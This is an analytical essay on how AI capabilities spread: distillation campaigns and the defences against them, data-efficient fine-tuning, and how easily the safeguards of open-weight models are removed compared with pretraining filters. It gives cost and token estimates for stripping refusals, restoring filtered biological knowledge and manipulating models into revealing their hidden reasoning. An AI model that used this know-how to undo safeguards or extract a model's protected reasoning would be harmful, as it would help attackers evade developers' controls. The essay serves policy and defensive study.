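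Confidential access is still much better than none. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR, which had seen the private version of the report and other internal data, also thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had trouble reaching that conclusion. A second group of inspectors with the same access, perhaps from a government institute, could check METR's interpretation without making any methods public.

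Restrictions on what everyone may publish would go much further than a company's own redactions. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, proposed an international agreement under which the United States, China and other countries would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Barnett argues that limits on compute would need support from other measures, such as laws, and that slower progress is probably worth the drawbacks, but doesn't propose a publication ban.

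Restrictions on publishing training methods would have to apply before anyone knew which methods mattered. Researchers usually publish after small experiments, before they know whether an idea will help a frontier model, so an official would have to block many useless papers to stop one important one. A restriction in one country would also do little about papers from elsewhere, and the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes some of the most detailed accounts of how to train a large model.

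A publication ban would do serious harm to science. Because an earlier team had published its method, Stern and colleagues could show that its reported gain of 5.4 percent disappeared under different random starting values. Without publication, other groups would have kept believing in the gain or wasted compute discovering the mistake separately. Universities and small companies would also lose more than the leaders, which have large research staffs and could keep sharing ideas internally. A ban meant to stop capabilities from spreading could therefore leave the leaders further ahead, with fewer outsiders able to understand their work.

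### A method that needs very little compute

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that the most important method may need very little compute. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, Byrnes claims that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out, and that large language models don't use it. Byrnes guesses that once somebody gets such an algorithm to do anything impressive, making it far more capable than people would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. A small group could then build the most powerful AI in the world before regulators had noticed the approach.

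The compute figures are less far-fetched than they sound. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what a human brain does. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so growing up would take

10¹⁵ × 6.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a fifteenth of V4-Pro's pretraining compute and would cost around $2 million at the price Magic paid. To fit the twenty years into three months, the program would have to run 80 times faster than a brain, which would take about 200 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed. It would also have to run in parallel across those 200 chips. But Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain and allows a small chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. Twenty years at that rate would take about 65,000 times V4-Pro's compute.

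A cheap learner might still be expensive to find. Magic's earlier full-scale models took 41 times the compute of its half-million-dollar run, and Magic was improving a kind of model that already worked. Josephson's argument also applies, since the largest gains so far have appeared mainly in large models. Byrnes could answer that animals with much smaller brains than ours also learn quickly, so a modest computer might be enough to show that a brain-like algorithm works.

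Another objection is that if the brain's learning rule were simple, one of the thousands of neuroscientists and AI researchers who have looked for it should have found it. Their failure makes a simple rule less likely, but one could still exist, since nobody built a transformer until 2017 even though researchers could have done so years earlier.

The leading companies might also find the algorithm first, with the help of their AI models, or learn of it soon after somebody else does. They could then run it on hundreds of thousands of chips. That would not preserve their lead if another inventor's head start were decisive, and Byrnes expects AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman so quickly that a few months could be enough.

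The guess of 30 person-years is the weakest part of the argument. No AI method has gone from its first impressive result to outperforming people at everything with so little work, and language models have taken thousands of researchers and many years. Byrnes thinks this history is a poor guide because language models learn by imitating human text, while a brain-like learner would work things out for itself. No published experiment has tested that difference. If Byrnes is right, limits on compute would fail because the final training run would be too small to notice. Only secrecy would then keep the method from everyone with $2 million.

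## Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor can train its own model on a chatbot's answers, a technique called distillation. This passes on the abilities of the stronger model, called the teacher, to the model that learns from it, called the student, even though the answers reveal little about how the teacher was trained.

### How distillation works

The follower starts with a pretrained student model. It writes a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or reading contracts, and sends them to the teacher, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). It tests the replies, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic, and discards the bad ones. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining replies token by token, much as in pretraining. After enough examples, the student writes replies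 like the teacher's to prompts it has never seen.

In the original version of distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as the copies in Q Labs' q0 do. Outsiders normally see only the text, so their models learn less from each token. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, but nearly everyone uses it.

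Written reasoning makes up for some of the loss. The student learns almost nothing if the teacher answers a mathematics problem with just "17", but if the teacher also writes 10,000 tokens of working, the student can train on every step, including the false starts. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to keep their models' full reasoning private and show customers a summary.

A teacher can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. It also describes developers using Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain found, $200 to $2,000 a task, 20,000 tasks would cost $4 million to $40 million. Tasks from a chatbot probably have less reliable graders than purchased ones, so the true saving is smaller.

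### What the follower avoids paying for

Finding a good answer takes far more computation than copying one. Suppose a leader's model at first solves a type of programming task once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Early in reinforcement learning, the leader has to generate an average of a million tokens for each correct solution. After successful training, the model solves such tasks nearly every time, so a customer can get a correct solution from a single 10,000-token attempt.

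A follower with a weaker model saves even more. If its model solved the task only once in 100,000 attempts, the follower would have to generate a billion tokens for each success, and reinforcement learning would hardly get started. Training on the teacher's solutions can raise the success rate enough for the follower's own reinforcement learning to work.

The copying itself is cheap. Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, a follower would pay $80,000 for them. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes

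6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or roughly $2,400 at the price Magic paid for its half-million-dollar run. But somebody still has to pretrain the student. The students in the table below were Qwen2.5 models, and Alibaba had already paid for their pretraining.

### Patel's argument about catching up

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argues that trailing AI developers keep up by copying data through public APIs. They can't copy training tricks that way, so they would have more trouble catching up if tricks drove most progress. Patel concludes that data must be the main driver.

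Easy copying shows that a leader's answers make valuable training data, but not that the leader got ahead through better data. A teacher model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its design and the compute its developer spent. Even if a leader owed its whole advantage to a secret trick, a follower could still copy many of the resulting skills by training on the leader's answers. Tricks also spread more easily than Patel assumes, as DeepSeek's borrowing shows.

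The difference would matter if a leader found a secret way to train models on very little data. Followers could still copy the skills its model already had, but not its ability to learn new ones quickly. They would have to copy each new skill after the leader's model had learned it.

Patel's weaker claim, that copied answers help followers a lot, has better support. Epoch AI compared models trained on R1's answers with ordinary models and found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. The large gap between the two results is a reason to distrust both. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's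 small "mini" models are another example. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the small model does much worse on some tests.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of a several-fold saving in compute on this patchy evidence. A saving of that size would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. A follower that wants only one narrow skill can save much more.

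Smaller students lose more of the teacher's ability, as R1's students show:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

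The 7-billion-parameter student is only 4.5 points behind its teacher on MATH, where the teacher's score is close to the maximum, but more than 20 points behind on the other two tests. A buyer who saw only the MATH scores would think the copy was nearly perfect. Distilled models also tend to do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

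Distillation probably can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning either. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, points out that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings. A student trained only on successful solutions gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so followers still need practice environments and the chips to run them. A teacher's answers can most easily replace the worked examples that developers such as DeepSeek train on before reinforcement learning.

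A leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. Followers then have to train on answers from an older or weaker model.

### The accusations of 2026

The dispute over distillation became public in February. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

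Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, 3.4 million to Moonshot's and 150,000 to DeepSeek's. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, which comes to about 7,700 tokens each. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it got about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched particular employees. It hasn't published this evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is typical, followers can get a leader's data with almost no delay, and most of their lag must come from training or from things they can't copy.

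The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) describes the American reaction in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected.

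A watermark in this sense is presumably a statistical pattern in a model's writing that a student model picks up. It would be good evidence that a model had trained on another model's text, but not of how its developer got that text. People have posted many chatbot answers online, so any developer that trains on recent web pages takes in some of them.

In September, three American security agencies made the accusations official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation was the core of the six companies' strategy.

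Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The models they say Moonshot distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without deceiving anybody.

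The claim about the companies' core strategy is also doubtful for DeepSeek, unless it took far more from other American developers than Anthropic saw it take from Claude. Fedasiuk thinks Washington overestimates how much distillation explains. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its way of coordinating many AI agents. Magic noted that Kimi K3's pretraining appears more efficient than K2's. This suggests that Moonshot has made progress of its own, though copied text can also go into pretraining. Measuring what Fable's answers contributed would require training K3 again without them, which only Moonshot could do.

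The case against Alibaba involves far more data. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and kept the replies as training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of the misuse cases it describes, a distillation case, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models.

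China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

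Anthropic and the American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The ministry's argument is therefore a good one against banning distillation, but it doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

### What blocking achieves and what it costs

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) clarifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. The safeguards limit access to Claude's full reasoning, detect attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands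 of accounts.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training a student model, but they remain quite useful. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained students on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. Students trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Those trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 percent, so they failed about 44 percent more often. Without the student's score before distillation, we can't tell what share of the benefit the summaries preserved.

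OpenAI has reported similar progress. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes a campaign that began in July or earlier. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the models' private reasoning, but did not break into its systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out its defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, one kind of attack succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

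The companies report these numbers themselves, and they can count only the extraction they recognise. Anthropic would not count a distiller that behaves exactly like an ordinary customer, so the real reduction could be smaller than 90 percent.

Hiding a model's full reasoning to prevent copying also harms honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. A summary may omit that sign. Developers could show the full reasoning to customers whose identity they have checked, but large companies would qualify more easily than individuals or small start-ups.

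Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, but the company charges for blocked requests, so some honest users pay without getting an answer. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get. That seems worse for a wrongly suspected customer, who would notice a blocked request but might rely on an altered answer.

Blocking distillers also costs the developer money. Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away traffic of trillions of tokens, and that distillers can move to a less protected model. A developer that doesn't block them keeps their business. If only one or two leading developers block distillers, followers can still train on the next-best model's answers, which may be only slightly worse.

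### If students needed fewer examples

All of these defences limit how much data a follower can collect, so they would be less effective if greater data efficiency reduced the amount it needs. If a student model could learn from a tenth as many examples, distilling R1 would take 0.4 billion tokens instead of 4 billion. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is 40,000 exchanges instead of 400,000. A firm with 200 employees who each ask ten questions a day gets through 40,000 in about a month, so a developer would have trouble telling the distiller from an ordinary business.

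The table applies Anthropic's reported reduction to the earlier campaigns, assuming that every exchange was as long as MiniMax's.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.12 billion | 0.01 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion | 2.6 billion | 0.26 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion |
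| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.2 trillion | 120 billion | 12 billion |

If a student model needs 4 billion tokens, a 99 percent cut leaves only Alibaba's campaign with enough. If it needs only 0.4 billion, MiniMax's also gets enough. A tenfold gain in data efficiency would cancel a 90 percent cut, however many tokens the student needs. The 4 billion figure is only a rough guide, because copying the skills of a 2026 coding agent probably takes more data than copying R1's reasoning about mathematics and science.

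Distillation datasets are so small that many followers could afford data-saving methods whose compute would be too expensive for pretraining. Even at 170 times the compute, roughly what Q Labs' tenfold saving took, the $2,400 training run would cost only about $410,000. Nobody has shown that the same saving carries over to distilled answers, but Kim and colleagues' results on mathematical text suggest that it might, because they also came from further training of an existing model.

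More efficient students would also weaken a common argument for export controls on chips. Anthropic says distillation strengthens the case for these controls because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. Pretraining the student and the reinforcement learning that follows do require them. But a single training pass over 100 billion tokens of the teacher's answers, for a student with 49 billion active parameters (as many as V4-Pro), takes about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 percent of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. A student that needed fewer examples would use even less.

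### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

If followers depend heavily on copied answers, blocking the copying should slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the first evidence that it has. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. The company was hoping to finish the model by the end of the year, but new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

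Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That delay would be longer than Z.ai's, but it would come from a shortage of chips, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of distillation.

The evidence on Z.ai is thin. It comes from one anonymous person, who said blocking was only part of the reason for a weeks-long delay, and training a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters could easily run late anyway. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai can still make progress through better design with less of other people's data.

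If Patel is right and the safeguards hold, the lag of open models should grow in 2027. But the limits on overseas chips took effect within weeks of Anthropic's October announcement, so a longer lag alone wouldn't show which measure caused it. A better test would compare followers with similar access to chips but different access to strong teacher models. If the lag stayed at three or four months despite both measures, Patel's explanation would look much weaker.

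### What the law should punish

Distillation isn't illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. But American developers' terms of use forbid it when the aim is to build a competing model. A company that breaks those terms risks losing its account or being sued, which is a weak deterrent for a foreign company that wasn't supposed to have an account.

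Fedasiuk wants the United States to sanction Chinese developers for industrial-scale fraud but keep distillation itself legal. Any customer who receives a model's answers can turn them into training data, so a ban would be unenforceable. Even a successful ban would protect two or three leading companies and hurt everyone else who builds AI. Fedasiuk thinks existing American law is enough to punish the fraud, and expects that stopping it would slow but not end Chinese progress.

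This seems like the right place to draw the line, and it matches the outcome of the lawsuit by book authors against Anthropic, where the company paid for pirating books and not for training on them. American developers would find it awkward to argue for stricter rules on training on their models' answers than on training on other people's writing.

Bessent uses "theft" more broadly than Fedasiuk does, because his use could also cover a model that merely shows traces of an American one. Sanctions based on such traces could punish developers who had only trained their models on public web pages. They would also hurt American users. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

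A rule against fraud is hard to enforce because the government has to prove who controlled the accounts, and most of the evidence belongs to companies that compete with the accused. Before the Treasury imposed sanctions, an independent body could examine those records confidentially, as METR did with Anthropic's research data.

The rule would also treat followers differently depending on where they are. A Chinese developer can't buy access to Claude openly, so almost any large-scale distillation of Claude from China involves deception. A start-up in a country where Anthropic sells access could buy 40,000 answers under its own name and train on them, which would break its contract but require no fake accounts.

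## Adapting released models with little data, and what that does to their safeguards

A follower that copies a closed model has to collect the model's answers and train a student model on them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it directly instead, often with very little data. A hospital can use this to adapt a model to its records, but someone else can use it to remove the model's safeguards.

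### What people can do with the weights

A customer of a closed model can write prompts, attach documents and sometimes pay the developer to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. The developer still runs the model and can block requests, inspect the training examples and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model on anything, switch off any filter that came with it and run it without anyone monitoring its use.

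*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

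Honest users gain a lot from this freedom. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. A small firm can teach a model about its products and keep using that version for as long as it likes. Neither could afford to pretrain a model, and both probably have no more than a few thousand good training examples.

### Why a few examples can be enough

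In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Z.ai's open model GLM-4.5 on only 78 examples of software and research work. Four doctoral students produced the examples by working with GPT-5 in a command-line program until each task succeeded. GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 percent. Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score to only 47.8 percent. But the 78 examples were long, averaging 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total.

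Most of the gain seems to come from learning to work in one setting. On seven other scores, the average rose from 42.1 to 45.6 percent with the same command-line program and by about one point without it. Before the fine-tuning, GLM-4.5 had scored worse on these tests with the program than without it, so the examples probably taught it to use software that had been lowering its scores. The training tasks may also have closely resembled the test tasks. The paper illustrates its requests with a program for playing the board game Gomoku, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is to build a Gomoku game.

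A model can also learn to reason at length from few examples. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes s1-32B, which learned to do this from 1,000 worked problems. Training on the full pool of 59,000 problems gave no clear improvement.

The usual explanation is that the model picked up these abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning only draws them out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure this. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

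C(task, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program includes everything somebody adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or weight changes. If the shortest program is much shorter with the model than without it, the model already contains most of the information the task requires.

Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested open models on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for a strong score. Models that had only been pretrained could do as well, but they typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude.

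A short program may still be hard to find. The measure counts only the finished program, and finding that program may take far more data than it contains.

### Teaching a model something new

Fine-tuning on a few examples works much less well when the model doesn't already have the relevant knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning makes it more likely to hallucinate. Simply continuing pretraining on a small set of documents doesn't work well either. A model may need to see a fact worded in thousands of ways to learn it reliably, and a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A.

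Yang's solution is to turn a small collection of documents into a large one. A program called EntiGraph lists the people, places and ideas in each document, then has a language model write about how they relate. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens of new text from 265 short books and articles totaling 1.3 million tokens. Yang trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the new text and tested it on questions about the books. The training improved the model's accuracy 80 percent as much as letting it consult the books would have.

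This saves data by using more compute, but at this scale the compute is cheap. One training pass over the synthetic text takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs roughly $70 at the price Magic paid. Generating the text would cost more, about $9,000 at $20 per million tokens.

Other researchers are trying to make this simpler. *SPA* (2026) also expands a small collection into synthetic text, using carefully designed prompts. *KItCAT* (2026) reduces the need for synthetic text by randomly corrupting some input tokens while training the model to predict the original next token. Each pass over a document is then slightly different, which delays overfitting. It outperformed ordinary continued pretraining in three model families.

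| What the model learns | Data used | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| To follow instructions | 1,000 examples | Vergara-Browne and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| To reason at length | 1,000 worked problems | Yang |
| To work with one set of tools | 78 examples, 3.3 million tokens | Xiao and colleagues |
| The contents of a small library | 1.3 million tokens, expanded to 455 million | Yang |
| A broad field such as medicine | 15 to 47 billion tokens | Yang, citing earlier work |

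Speakers of a language with little written text face a harder problem than the hospital. The model may know hardly any of their language, so fine-tuning has little knowledge to draw out. A model used to generate extra training text would also have to know the language. These speakers would gain more than most from a learning method that really needed less data.

### Why most safeguards are easy to undo

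Developers usually add safeguards in post-training, by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so a little more training can make the model answer those requests again. Casper and colleagues report that in independent tests, even the best safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning last only several hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights).

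Thousands of open models with their safeguards disabled are already available online, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Greater data efficiency would make little difference to these safeguards, because removing them already takes little data.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

Fine-tuning cannot elicit dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by removing text about biological threats from the pretraining data. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent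 of the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter. To avoid working with dangerous information, they tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

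The team next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. An honest firm could therefore remove a less durable safeguard by accident.

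In absolute terms, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't many. They took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $50 to $100 at the hourly prices Denain and Wu assume. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting such data is.

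Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous text that somebody puts in its prompt. Another safeguard helped, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous text in the prompt. The experiment measured only whether models could answer factual questions, not whether they could help somebody carry out laboratory work.

Filters seem to work best on whole fields of science and less well on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost any training data. Computer security is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss proved ineffective. Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't easily tell why some fail.

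### Stronger filters in 2026

Two later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with only about 30 times less when whole documents were removed.

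In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made some of the removed text less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters and shows how much of each barrier would remain if learning became ten times as data-efficient.

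| Safeguard | Tokens needed to catch up | With tenfold data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Filtered documents, plus unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Filtered words and phrases | 230,000 | 23,000 |
| Filtered documents, plus training against medical text | 2.09 million | 209,000 |

Training against medical text made catching up about 20 times as slow as filtering alone did. It did little harm to the model's general ability and somewhat more to its knowledge of biology. But catching up still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

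These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The models and subjects differed, but the gap is probably due mainly to the different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands therefore means little unless we know what the model had to relearn.

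Some developers have released models before adding all the filters they plan to use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model released in November, describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves filters for other specific harms to future training.

### How data efficiency lowers the barrier

If restoring a filtered ability takes T tokens of fine-tuning, a model that learns k times as data-efficiently needs T/k. With T at 300 million, as in *Deep Ignorance*, a tenfold improvement would reduce the requirement to 30 million tokens. The 24,453 documents would fall to about 2,400, and if the cost of collecting them fell in proportion, it would drop from $200,000 to $20,000.

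As with distillation, the datasets are so small that extra compute hardly matters. Q Labs used 170 times as much compute to train with a tenth of the data. With the same increase in compute, O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning would cost at most $17,000, which a small group could afford.

The barrier could fall even faster than T/k, because filters miss some documents and a better learner gets more out of them. In a simple model, suppose an ability takes H tokens to learn from nothing and L tokens slip through the filter. Then

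barrier = H/k − L

If H is 303 million and L is 3 million, the filter misses about 1 percent and the barrier is 300 million tokens today. It falls to 27.3 million after a tenfold improvement and to 30,000 after a hundredfold one. The formula treats a token in pretraining as equal to one in fine-tuning, which is surely too simple. But Rathi and Radford also worry that very capable models could learn from the few samples that get through. They mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

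Data efficiency would also help developers who filter dangerous text out of training data. A strict filter removes a lot of harmless text too, but a data-efficient model could learn the harmless subjects from what remained, so developers could filter more strictly. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether more data-efficient models need stricter filters.

No published experiment seems to have tested the T/k relation directly. Glarou and Jaggi's results offer a hint, because larger models generally learn more from each token. As their models grew ninefold, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell from 130,000 to 100,000. When the extra training against medical text was added to filtering, the number rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million. The larger models also had to match a better unfiltered model, so neither trend isolates the effect of data efficiency. A cleaner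 test would be to restore the same medical knowledge in identical models, using two learning methods whose data efficiency differs by a known factor. That factor might be smaller for a narrow subject than for general text.

### Guarding small datasets

If data is the main obstacle to restoring a dangerous ability, governments and scientists could try to keep the most dangerous data scarce. Biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting biological data into levels, much like laboratory biosafety levels. Nearly all data would stay open, and only vetted users could get the most hazardous data. For similar reasons, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for its open DNA model, Evo 2. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the text that their filter had removed, since publishing it would have saved an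 attacker the work of finding it. Researchers have to apply for access to the WMDP biology documents that the team used for fine-tuning.

Data-efficient learning would weaken such controls. Restricting the few large collections may be enough when an attacker needs 24,000 documents. But if 2,400 were enough, more people could gather them from published papers, and more laboratories would have that many in their own files.

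It would also make small collections more important to protect. A laboratory with 2,000 relevant documents has about 8 percent of what an attacker needs in the first case and over 80 percent in the second. A rule that covered only large datasets would miss a collection that small, so officials would have to judge datasets by what a model could learn from them, and revise that judgement as training methods improved.

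Controls are most promising for unpublished experimental results, because nobody can recall copies of results already published. But controls can also hinder useful research. Open data made the rivals to AlphaFold possible, and restrictions on pathogen data could slow work on vaccines. Vetting users would reduce that harm, but small laboratories in poor countries would probably find it hardest to get approval.

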